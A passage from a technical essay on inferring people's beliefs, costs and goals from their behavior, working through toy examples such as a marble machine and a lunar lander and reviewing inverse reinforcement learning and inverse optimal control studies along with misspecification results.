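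The sheep test is closer to what an observer needs, because it shows participants the result. Someone who watches the van hit a sheep doesn't have to predict what any action will do, so their choice is evidence about their goal whatever they believe about steering. The recordings should start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Knox and colleagues found that when recordings stop partway, a model based on how far each recording departs from the best possible decisions predicted people's choices better than a model that adds up the rewards shown. The two models make the same predictions when the recordings have the same start, the task is finished and the outcome of each action is certain.

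The lander study could have used such comparisons to check its assumptions about how much players minded speed and tilt. Players could have watched a quick, rough landing and a slow, gentle one from the same starting point and said which was better. A few dozen such choices would have provided some evidence that didn't depend on how well anyone could fly.

### A hidden cost in the marble machine

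The machine with two buttons and three cups shows how much harm an overlooked preference can do. The person believes that button A is 0.4 more likely than B to send the marble left, 0.4 less likely to send it right, and equally likely to send it to the middle. Now suppose that A is stiff, and that pressing it costs the person as much as losing 0.4 points. With β at 1, the choice rule becomes

log [π(A) / π(B)] = Σₒ [T(o | A) − T(o | B)] R(o) − 0.4

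The observer doesn't know about the stiff button, so they leave out the last term and divide the log-odds by the reward, as before.

| Cup worth 2 points | Log-odds of pressing A | Difference the observer infers | Difference the person believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Right | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

An observer who stops at the minimum of two tasks, for the left and middle cups, infers differences of 0.2 and −0.2, and therefore 0 for the right cup. The belief (0.2, −0.2, 0) does not look suspicious, and it fits both tasks perfectly. But it implies that the person will press each button half the time when the right cup is worth 2 points. In fact, they press A only 23 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of −0.6.

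The third task reveals an error and provides enough information to correct it. The differences in belief add up to 0, so when the observer adds the three log-odds, only the cost remains, subtracted three times. The sum is 0.4 − 0.4 − 1.2 = −1.2, so the cost is 0.4. Adding 0.4 to each of the log-odds and dividing by 2 gives the correct differences of 0.4, 0 and −0.4.

This takes a fair amount of data. With 45 choices on each task, the standard error of the sum is about 0.56, so a sum of −1.2 would be just over two standard errors from zero. The observer could reasonably suspect a hidden cost but would have only a rough idea of its size.

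Larger payments also reduce the error in each inferred difference, which is the cost divided by the reward. Raising the reward from 2 points to 6 cuts the error from 0.2 to about 0.07. The person can still have other preferences, as long as they are small compared with the payment. But the reward can't be so high that the person presses the same button every time.

The check detects any preference that shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every task. If the person enjoys hearing the marble land on the left, the sum will again differ from zero, and the same correction will recover the beliefs, although the observer won't know whether effort or enjoyment caused the shift. The check doesn't detect someone who cares half as much about the points as the observer assumes, because that person's choices imply differences of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, which add up to 0. It also doesn't detect someone who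 is trying to lose. That person's choices imply differences of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the observer would infer consistent beliefs that are the reverse of the person's real ones. For these cases, the observer needs evidence about the goal from outside the task, such as the comparisons of finished recordings.

People also differ in how burdensome they find the same action, so a single correction for everybody may not be enough. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, cites evidence that patients with major depression find physical effort more burdensome than healthy people do. An observer who ignored this could wrongly conclude that a depressed patient who is reluctant to press a stiff button believes the button has little effect.

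### Why a belief might stay false

Even when people pursue the given goal, it is hard to blame their errors on false beliefs, since people who see the results of their actions should learn from them. A reviewer raised this problem about the simulated grid users of Reddy and colleagues, and wondered whether the researchers had asked for one press at a time without showing what it did.

The puzzle is stronger when the error is more obvious. The pilot who thinks coasting leads to a crash 10 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 80 per cent, has about an even chance of crashing on all of the first three coasts. If the pilot's belief were true, that would happen once in a thousand times. Nobody would believe the 10 per cent figure for long. But suppose someone thinks button A sends the marble left 60 per cent of the time, and the real figure is 50 per cent. They would need to watch about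 100 marbles before the results were two standard errors from what they expected, and most people don't keep count.

Errors can therefore last a long time if they are small and the environment is unpredictable, or if they do little harm, as with the monkeys. A large error about something easy to see, such as which way an arrow key moves a marker, should disappear within minutes. If a fit shows that kind of error in a practiced user, the observer should look for another explanation first.

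The arrangement the reviewer described, in which people make one press at a time and don't see the results, would be a good way to calibrate. Beliefs can't change if the person learns nothing from each press, and slow reactions don't matter without a time limit. But people may answer differently when they have time to think. Someone who knows from school how falling objects behave might brake at the right height in a still picture but too late in the game.

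### Separating beliefs from costs in a foraging task

A more ambitious approach includes several possible causes in one model and uses the behavior to distinguish between them. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal makes nearly the best choices it can under a model of the world that may be wrong. They try to recover both the animal's model and its costs.

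In their task, an animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random. The animal can't see inside, but the color of the box gives an unreliable hint. At each step it can wait, walk, or press a button to open the box in front of it.

The foraging animal has to estimate whether there is food in the box right now. The lander players didn't need this kind of belief, because they could see the whole situation on the screen. The animal's estimate depends on the colors it has seen, how long ago it last opened the box, and the rates at which it thinks food appears and disappears. Those rates are part of its internal dynamics model, and they can be wrong.

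In the simulation, food appeared in an empty first box with probability 0.15 per step, and disappeared from a full one with probability 0.05. The simulated animal believed that these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving the colors aside, the chance of finding food after emptying the box works out as follows:

| Steps since the box was emptied | Real chance of food | Chance the animal expects |
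|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The animal is too hopeful at first and too pessimistic later. A dislike of pressing the button, by contrast, makes every press less attractive by the same amount, however long the animal has waited. An observer can use this difference in timing to tell the false belief from the dislike. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a similar advantage in a task where people watch two places for brief events. The timing of their eye movements depends on how their expectations change from moment to moment, not on what the picture looks like.

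Wu and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps from a simulated animal with false beliefs about both boxes and about the colors. The animal also had its own penalties for pressing and walking and a small reward for resting. The researchers measured rewards and penalties in units of one piece of food, so the observer knew part of the goal in advance. The fitted values were close to the true ones, but the fit overestimated how hopeful the animal was about food and compensated with a higher penalty for pressing the button.

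The two errors can offset each other because a single press is worth roughly the chance of food minus the cost. A chance of 0.6 with a cost of 0.3 is worth 0.3, and so is a chance of 0.7 with a cost of 0.4. Only the pattern over many presses distinguishes the two cases, and 5,000 steps were not quite enough to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues expect the discrepancy to shrink with more data.

To check the fit, the researchers also simulated a second animal with the fitted values. It chose each action about as often as the original and spent about as long in each place, which they take as a sign that the fit was good. But the two animals had somewhat different beliefs and costs, so a model can reproduce behavior closely without getting the beliefs quite right. Measuring the cost of pressing separately, for example with a box that visibly contains food, could make the estimates of beliefs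 more accurate.

A later paper, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), looks for evidence beyond behavior. Pitkow, one of its authors, explains in a talk of the same name that they trained an artificial neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from what it did, and then looked for those beliefs in its internal activity. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, the researchers gain confidence in the inferred beliefs if those beliefs rise and fall with the activity. The test is useful because the fixed effort of pressing a button would not rise and fall with the chance of food. It worked on the artificial network, but an animal's brain is far harder to record in full.

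### Finding a firefly from memory

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to continuous movement. In their task, which comes from virtual reality experiments, a target called a firefly appears briefly on the ground, and an animal has to travel to where it was and stop close enough to earn a reward. There are no landmarks, so the animal can judge its position only by watching the ground's texture flow past and keeping track of how far it has gone.

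Someone who keeps stopping short of the firefly may think they move faster than they do, have a poor sense of how fast the ground is passing, or dislike traveling. Kwon and colleagues represent all three possibilities with one set of numbers, θ, which covers the dynamics the animal assumes, the noise in what it sees, and its rewards and penalties.

Solving the planning problem again for every candidate θ would take too long. The researchers instead trained a single neural network on the whole range of values, so that it could act well for any θ they gave it. They then searched for the θ that best explained a recording. The observer knows where the animal was and what it did but not what it saw, so the method imagines many possible series of observations and maximizes their average of

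Σₜ [log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

Here oₜ is an imagined observation at time t, O is its probability given the animal's true position sₜ, and bₜ is where the animal would think it was after the observations so far. The second term is high when the recorded action aₜ would have made sense for an animal with that belief. The assumed dynamics affect both bₜ and the policy π, because the animal uses them to track its position and to plan.

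Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal whose θ they knew, and the estimates closely matched the true values. They didn't compare it with other methods because they knew of none that could solve the same problem. The simulated animal belonged to the family of animals that the network had learned to imitate. The test therefore shows that the recordings contain enough information to separate these causes if the list of causes is complete. It can't show what the method would estimate for an animal that has correct beliefs but reacts late.

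### Following a moving target

Researchers who study movement use the term "inverse optimal control" for inferring what a person is trying to minimize, and sometimes what they believe, from how they move. In the main experiment of *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022), three people used a computer mouse to follow a blurry target that wandered randomly across a noisy screen.

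The instructed goal was to keep the cursor on the target. Straub and Rothkopf allow for the possibility that people also try to save effort, so that they minimize

Σₜ [(distance between target and cursor at time t)² + c × (size of the movement command at time t)²]

The number c measures how far the person's goal departs from the instructions. If c is zero, they care only about following the target. Including c lets the study test whether people pursue the given goal as well as what they believe.

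The researchers compared four models. The simplest attributes all errors to poor vision. The next adds random variation in hand movements and uncertainty about the cursor's position, and the third also assumes that the person tries to limit effort. The fullest also allows the person to be wrong about how the target moves. They might think it takes larger or smaller random steps than it does, or that it tends to keep going in the same direction.

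To check that the data could separate these causes, Straub and Rothkopf simulated people with 200 different combinations of values and tried to estimate those values from the simulated data. With two minutes of tracking, their estimates of how blurry the person's vision was fell between about 20 per cent below and 30 per cent above the true value. They also fitted all four models to data from simulated people who disliked effort or had false beliefs. The models that ignored effort overestimated how poor the person's vision was, because they had no other way to account for the errors. In every case, a statistical comparison identified the model that had generated the data.

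The lander study lacks that last test. Fitting beliefs to the landings of Reddy's slow-reacting simulated pilot would show directly whether inverse soft Q-learning infers a false belief from slow reactions alone. The monkey study included a comparable check for correlated noise.

For the three real people, the fullest model explained the tracking much better than the one based on vision alone, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. Two of the three acted as though the target tended to keep moving in the same direction, although each step was random. They had been watching the target the whole time, so this is some evidence that a false belief can survive plenty of feedback. In another experiment, three people followed a target with a finger, and the fullest model again did best for two. Correct beliefs and a dislike of effort better explained the third person's movements.

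The same people had also taken a conventional vision test, in which they compared the positions of two of the same blurry targets shown one after the other. This gave the researchers an independent measure of visual uncertainty, one of the causes. Except with the faintest targets, the fullest model's estimate of visual uncertainty was on average 2.39 times the conventional one, compared with 3.46 times for the model based on vision alone. The original article reported these figures as 1.20 and 1.73. Straub and Rothkopf explained in *Correction* (2024) that their code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided.

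Straub and Rothkopf say that the correction doesn't change their conclusions, and the fullest model is still the closer of the two. But its estimate is more than twice the independent measure, which suggests that the model may still be attributing to vision an effect that has another cause. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, since even conventional vision tests often disagree with each other. The researchers also did not fit reaction time, so if someone reacted more slowly than the model allowed for, the fit would have had to account for the lag in some other way.

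The researchers did not independently measure people's beliefs about the target's motion. They could have asked people to point to where the target would go next, or made the target actually keep its direction in some trials to see whether the fitted belief changed.

### Uncertainty that looks like a preference

The tracking study relied on linear equations, which don't describe a jointed arm. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction by approximating nonlinear equations as linear ones near the recorded path. The method needs a record of the person's movements, but not of the commands that produced them.

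They tested it on simulated versions of four tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. In each task they estimated the penalties for effort and for still moving at the end, and the noise in the simulated person's movements and in what the person saw. They did this for 100 combinations of true values per task, with 50 recorded movements for each combination, and compared the results with a method that assumes the person sees everything clearly. An error of 0.11 below means the estimate was typically off by 11 per cent.

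| Task | Median error, allowing for noisy vision | Median error, assuming clear vision |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The comparison is a little one-sided because the researchers gave every simulated person noisy vision, which the rival method cannot represent. But it does show how large the errors can become when a model leaves out one real cause.

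In a fifth task, a simulated person has to reach a target in a dark room with a light at one side. When they judge their own position, their typical error is 0.2 times their distance from the light, so at 5 units away it is 1 unit. The sensible plan is to walk towards the light first, find out where they are, and then go to the target.

Someone who likes being near the light would also go there first. The simulated person had no such preference. Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision in the dark, whereas the method that assumed clear vision attributed it to a liking for the bright side of the room. The marble machine example had the opposite error, in which a hidden preference was mistaken for a false belief.

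These tests did not include any false beliefs about how actions work, although the method can in principle include them. Straub and colleagues also warn that the method probably won't work with many unknowns, because different combinations of values can explain the same behavior. The researcher has to know the form of the equations and estimate only a few numbers, which is less restrictive for a laboratory task than for driving through a city.

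### Measuring each cause with its own task

Measuring some of the causes beforehand also keeps the number of unknowns small. *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression on Sensorimotor, Motivational and Goal-Setting Functions* uses two tasks with the same joystick. In the first, a car appeared and began to move after a random wait, and participants pushed the joystick fully forward as soon as they noticed the movement. In the second, they drove a virtual car to a stop sign as quickly as they could without crossing the line. They did the first task 120 times before the driving task and again afterwards.

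The simple task requires no planning and almost no knowledge of how the car responds, so it measures how fast someone can notice and react. The observer can subtract the effect of slow reactions from the person's errors in the harder task. Suppose a lander player is falling at 10 metres a second and needs 10 metres to stop, but starts braking at a height of 5 metres, which is 5 metres too late. If a separate task shows that they react 0.3 seconds late, they must have decided to brake at 8 metres. Slow reactions explain 3 of the 5 metres, and the other 2 need a different explanation, such as a belief that the engine is stronger than it is.

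The result depends on how well the simple task matches the harder one. Choosing among six thruster commands probably takes longer than pushing a joystick forward, so the real delay may be more than 0.3 seconds, and the false belief may account for less than 2 metres of the error. The simple task would match better if the player had to press a named thruster command whenever a light came on during an actual descent.

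Poor planning is harder to isolate, because nearly all of these methods assume that people plan well given what they believe. *Frugal inference for control* relaxes a related assumption by accounting for the effort of keeping one's beliefs up to date. It suggests that this effort could explain how quite different ways of thinking do equally well under the same conditions. If so, an observer can't tell from good performance alone which way of thinking a person is using.

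Single choices partly avoid this problem. The marble machine requires no planning, so poor planning can't be mistaken for a false belief there. The observer could then put the same two buttons into a longer game that requires thinking several moves ahead. If the player chose sensibly in the single rounds but badly in the longer game, their beliefs about the buttons probably didn't cause the errors.

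## Whether the fitted model holds beyond the calibration tasks

An observer fits a belief on tasks with known goals so they can use it where the goal is unknown. This assumes that the belief carries over to new tasks, which the calibration data can't support. Suppose someone playing the marble game acts on 50 known tasks as though button A favors the left cup. They may hold that belief on every task, or their belief may depend on the task, so that on the 51st they act as though A favors the right cup. Both explanations fit the first 50 tasks perfectly, and calibrating on the 51st as well would leave the same uncertainty about the 52nd.

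Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Even then, a complicated enough planner could do anything on the next task, so they also penalize large weights in the network that imitates the person, to keep the network simple. They call their assumption strong. It seems reasonable to them for variations of one task, but they write that people "likely have different biases for different tasks, because they may have domain-specific heuristics".

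A lander player might use a heuristic, such as firing the main engine when the craft is level with the tops of the flags. The fitted model would represent this habit as a belief about gravity or game speed, and would then predict hovering mistakes that the player doesn't make.

A fitted model can fail because the goal is new, time has passed, someone else is using the machine, or the machine has changed. The evidence for each is quite different.

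### New goals

Reddy et al. and Shah et al. both used fitted models to infer unknown rewards, but only with simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed with faults that did not depend on the goal. The results show that the calculations work if this assumption is true.

The lander players and the monkeys pursued the same set of goals throughout, so their data can't show whether the fitted model holds beyond the calibration tasks. The closest evidence from people comes from studies of what a person means by each command. The mapping that Li and colleagues learned from questions about isolated movements helped their volunteers pour and carry, but the calibration that Hariri and colleagues tested did not improve steering. Neither study fitted a model of what people expect to happen after a command.

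### Beliefs that change with practice

A fitted belief can also go out of date. Suppose calibration shows that the pilot who can burn or coast puts the chance that coasting causes a crash at 0.1. After a few crashes, the pilot raises this to 0.3, and then coasts half the time with a new cargo. If a quick landing is still worth 2, then 2(0.7) + 0.3c = 0, where c is the value of a crash, so c is about −4.7. An observer still using the old belief would calculate −18. As the pilot learns how dangerous coasting is and becomes more cautious, this observer will wrongly conclude that the pilot cares more about the cargo.

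Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, fitted the learning as well as the belief. They write the person's belief at time t as a short list of numbers, θₜ, and assume that it changes according to a rule:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, u₀, …, uₜ)

Here θ₀ is the belief the person starts with, the x's are the states they have seen, and the u's are the commands they have given. Tian and colleagues don't assume any particular rule, such as ideal statistical reasoning. They use a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, and train it to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

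maximize Σₜ log π(uₜ | xₜ; θₜ)

This is the criterion Reddy and colleagues use for the recorded actions, except that the belief can now differ at every step. Each new belief requires computing a new plan, which would normally take far too long. Tian and colleagues therefore approximate the machine's motion with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic function, because the best plan then has a known solution.

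The method was tested on simulated learners with known beliefs. One kind adjusted its belief after every observation, and another ignored small surprises. With 50 demonstrations per environment, the network's estimates of the learners' current beliefs improved as it got better at explaining their commands. A robot that used the fitted rule to plan its teaching corrected the learners' beliefs faster than practice alone, and about as well as a robot that knew the true rule.

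In the study with people, 12 volunteers steered a robot arm with seven joints by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to move it to four places on a table in order. The software made the arm drift consistently in one direction, and the volunteers had to discover this for themselves. Tian and colleagues trained the network on recordings of their steering, then used it to teach ten other people. Each of the ten steered one arm with teaching and one without, and the two arms drifted in different directions. They made three attempts with each arm, each lasting about a minute.

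During teaching, the arm carried out the average of the person's command and one chosen by the robot. At first the robot exaggerated the drift, apparently to make it easier to notice. People's own commands were closer to the best possible ones with teaching than without (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = 0.001). But people did not feel they had performed better or understood the arm better. Tian and colleagues suggest the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference.

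This is good evidence that the teaching improved people's commands, but much weaker evidence that the network had tracked their beliefs. Tian and colleagues could not observe those beliefs, so they used the quality of the commands as a substitute. They did not try a robot that exaggerated the drift for the first few seconds, which might have taught people just as well. They also did not test whether a changing belief predicted people's commands better than a fixed one. They warn that if a person has some other fault, such as planning only a short way ahead, the network will fit the resulting commands by estimating the wrong beliefs.

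A simpler precaution is to occasionally repeat a task with a known goal and refit the model, much as Golub and colleagues did when they changed their monkey's cursor. This takes more of the person's time, but the observer doesn't need a theory of how the person learns.

### Other people

Tian and colleagues' robot study also tested whether a model carries over from one group of people to another, since none of the ten pupils had supplied training data. Reddy and colleagues helped each lander player with a model fitted to earlier players. Both teams could therefore help people without first calibrating the model to them. But the two groups in the robot study were very alike, since everyone was between 18 and 34, came from the same campus community and had a technical background.

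A pooled model works only when people make the same mistake. Suppose half the players of the marble game think button A's probability of sending the marble left is 0.4 higher than button B's, and the other half think it is 0.4 lower. As a group, they will press the two buttons equally often on a task that rewards the left cup. An observer who pools their choices will conclude that players see no difference between the buttons, which is false for every player. Underestimating gravity and neglecting inertia may well be common mistakes, but mixed-up buttons probably differ from person to person, and someone with an unusual disability may make mistakes that nobody in the pool makes.

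### Other environments

When the machine changes, the observer has to predict a belief that the person may not have formed yet. Suppose that real gravity is 10 and someone playing a lander game acts as though it were 8. Gravity is then reduced to 5. The observer could reasonably carry over the fitted belief in two ways, which predict opposite mistakes. If the player still expects 8, they will brake too early. If they always think gravity is a fifth weaker than it is, they will expect 4 and brake too late.

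The monkeys adapted gradually, which suggests that the old belief is the better guess just after a change and a worse one later. A confusion between two buttons should carry over more easily than a belief about gravity, because a person can mistake "left" for "up" whatever the craft weighs.

Shah and colleagues tested whether their trained planners could predict a person's moves on grids with moved walls. The planner trained on known rewards correctly predicted 61.8 per cent of the overconfident person's moves, compared with 61.6 per cent for a planner trained to be perfect. For the underconfident person, the figures were 61.4 and 60.9 per cent. These differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, so learning the person's faults gave no clear advantage on the new grids. Several moves are often equally good, so it is hard for any method to score highly.

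An observer can infer rewards well but still predict moves poorly. For the perfect planner, the exact planning calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward but predicted only 25.7 per cent of the moves on the new maps. Random guessing among the five available actions would have predicted 20 per cent.

Even a perfect model of the person's beliefs does not guarantee that an inferred reward will be useful elsewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for all the standard models of choice when the new environment has different dynamics. In the marble machine, for example, if the person thinks both buttons are equally likely to send the marble to the middle cup, their choices reveal nothing about what that cup is worth to them. The observer then can't tell whether the person would want to press A on a new machine where A usually sends the marble to the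 middle. A different starting position doesn't cause this problem, because the proof covers every state the person could reach.

### How an error in the belief changes the inferred reward

The marble machine makes it easy to calculate how much an error in the fitted belief matters. As before, the person believes A is 0.4 more likely than B to send the marble left and 0.4 less likely to send it right. On a new task with unknown rewards, they choose A over B with log-odds of 0.8, so the left cup must be worth 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 points more to them than the right one.

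With 45 calibration choices on the left cup, the standard error of the believed difference was about 0.16. If the fit is one standard error too low, the observer divides by 0.24 and gets 3.3 points; if it is one standard error too high, the observer divides by 0.56 and gets 1.4. Because the observer divides by the believed difference, underestimating it causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount.

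The observer in this example at least knows which cup the person prefers. With a fitted belief of −0.4, they would get that wrong too, and conclude that the right cup was worth 2 points more. The fitted belief is unlikely to have the wrong sign if the person's belief is strong. But if the person thinks that A is only 0.1 more likely to send the marble left, a fit to 45 choices will have the wrong sign about one time in four. An observer should therefore be reluctant to infer rewards from actions that the person thinks make little difference.

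When people plan many steps ahead, small errors can add up. Hong and colleagues, whose linear bound on the reward error depends on how far the person's policy diverges from the assumed one, also bound that divergence for a false belief about dynamics:

average KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, and R_max is the size of the largest reward. To find Δ, the observer takes the difference between the true and assumed beliefs for each possible next state, ignores the signs, and adds them up. Δ is the largest such total for any state and action. If the fit moves half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, Δ is 0.01. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the divergence is then at most 8. That is more than the 6.3 in the pilot example for an observer who skipped calibration altogether. If γ is 0.99, the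 bound is 800. It proves that the damage shrinks in proportion to the error in the belief, but it is far too loose to tell an observer that a particular fit is good enough.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or risk a longer walk past lava to a goal of unknown value. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, but the person thought this happened less often. As the person's real behavior diverged further from the assumed behavior, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally. The same false belief caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the person's behavior more there. How wrong a belief is therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it distorts the inferred value, because some false beliefs hardly affect what a person does.

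They also collected Lunar Lander play from ten people, trained one network to imitate all of it, and treated this network as the person. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was. At first it assumed a nearly perfect pilot. As they mixed in more of the imitated human play, the inferred location steadily improved.

This experiment is easier than the problem an observer usually faces, because mixing in the correct answer moves the assumed model directly towards the truth, whereas fitting a belief can introduce new errors.

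### Whether a small error is safe

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that when the observer's model of the dynamics is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. This holds for the standard models of choice, including the soft choice rule. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they had presumed that slightly wrong dynamics would do only slight harm.

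The distance between two reward functions depends on how they rank policies. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. By the theorem, an observer who assumes the wrong dynamics cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which the paper describes as very large.

A choice with large stakes shows how this can happen. Suppose button A sends the marble left or right with equal probability, and B always sends it to the middle. The person knows this. To them the left cup is worth 97, the right cup −99 and the middle cup 0. Pressing A is therefore worth −1, and they press it 27 per cent of the time. The observer knows what the middle and right cups are worth, but has fitted a belief that A goes left with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. To find the value of the left cup, L, the observer solves

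0.49L − 0.51 × 99 = −1

and gets 101. This is only 4 per cent too high. But with the real probabilities, A now seems to be worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 99 = 1, so software acting on the person's behalf would press the button they want to avoid. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the inferred reward is as far from the truth as it can be. If the fitted belief were wrong by 0.001 instead of 0.01, stakes ten times as large would have the same effect.

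The reversal happens only when large gains and losses almost cancel out, and the mistake loses the person only 1 point in a game where the cups are worth nearly 100. In the pilot example, a fitted crash probability of 0.12 instead of 0.1 led to an estimated crash value of −14.7 instead of −18. With the real crash probability of 0.8, coasting is worth about −11 by the first figure and −14 by the second. With either figure, the software would choose to burn the engine, so the error doesn't change that decision.

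Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This result is less serious than it sounds, because their measure counts the reversal of even a slight preference as a complete reversal. For example, if someone who barely prefers button A presses it 51 per cent of the time and an observer records 49 per cent, the observer will conclude that they prefer B.

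They criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. Doubling every reward can change those numbers a lot without changing what the person wants, while two sets of very small rewards can be close together yet imply opposite preferences. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and rely on a log-concavity condition that is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged most of these limitations themselves.

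These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate study what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues study average results under favorable conditions. Someone designing a typing aid or a game could reasonably rely on the average, but doing so would be rash for a wheelchair near a staircase, where the possible gains and losses are large. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid the worst cases, as long as the limits don't exclude the true one.

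If the observer uses the wrong value for choice consistency, β, but everything else is correct, the inferred reward still ranks policies in the right order, so the error is harmless by their measure. On the marble machine, assuming a β of 2 instead of 1 halves every inferred difference between cups but doesn't change any preference.

Misjudging what kind of mistake a person makes can be much more serious. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare an observer who knew what kind of irrationality a person had with one who always assumed noisy choices. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes noisy choices concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

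### A test of transfer

The most direct test is to fit the model on some goals and predict what the same person does when given a new one. The observer knows the new goal but doesn't fit the model to any of the new choices. The model has to predict those choices better than simpler models do.

Suppose the person playing the marble game thinks that pressing A instead of B raises the probability of the marble going left by 0.4 and lowers the probability of it going right by 0.4, when the reverse is true. In the calibration tasks, they press A 69 per cent of the time when the left cup is worth 2 points and 50 per cent of the time when the middle cup is worth 2 points. In the new task, the right cup is worth 2 points, and they press A 31 per cent of the time. The score in the table is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the button the person pressed, so lower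 is better.

| Model | Predicted share of A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted belief | 31% | 0.62 |
| Real dynamics, with β fitted | 50% | 0.69 |
| Average of the calibration choices | 60% | 0.78 |
| Real dynamics, with β = 1 | 69% | 0.92 |

The second model attributes all errors to noise. Because the person did worse than chance on the left cup, its best fit is β = 0, which predicts random presses. The third model leaves out the goal and predicts that the person will act as before. The fitted belief scores better than both, and about 40 choices would typically make the data 20 times more probable under it than under the noise model. These figures assume exact calibration. A belief fitted from 45 choices per task would score about 0.64 on average, still the best of the four.

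For the lander, the goals would have to differ in more than the position of the flags. Players could try to land gently, land as fast as possible, hover at a marked height, and land using as little fuel as possible. The researchers would fit each player's beliefs on three of these goals, predict their play on the fourth, and repeat, leaving out each goal in turn. They should also include a model with the real physics and a reaction delay measured in a separate task, since hovering should help distinguish late braking from a false belief about gravity.

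The researchers could then hide the goal from the observer and count how often each model identifies it correctly. Goal identification needs a separate score because a method can be good at recovering rewards and poor at predicting moves, as the grids with moved walls showed. The researchers could use the same recordings to test whether a model fitted to the other players does as well as one fitted to the player being observed. Testing the remaining kinds of transfer would require the players to come back a few weeks later and fly again, once with the familiar craft and once with weaker gravity, before anyone refitted the model.
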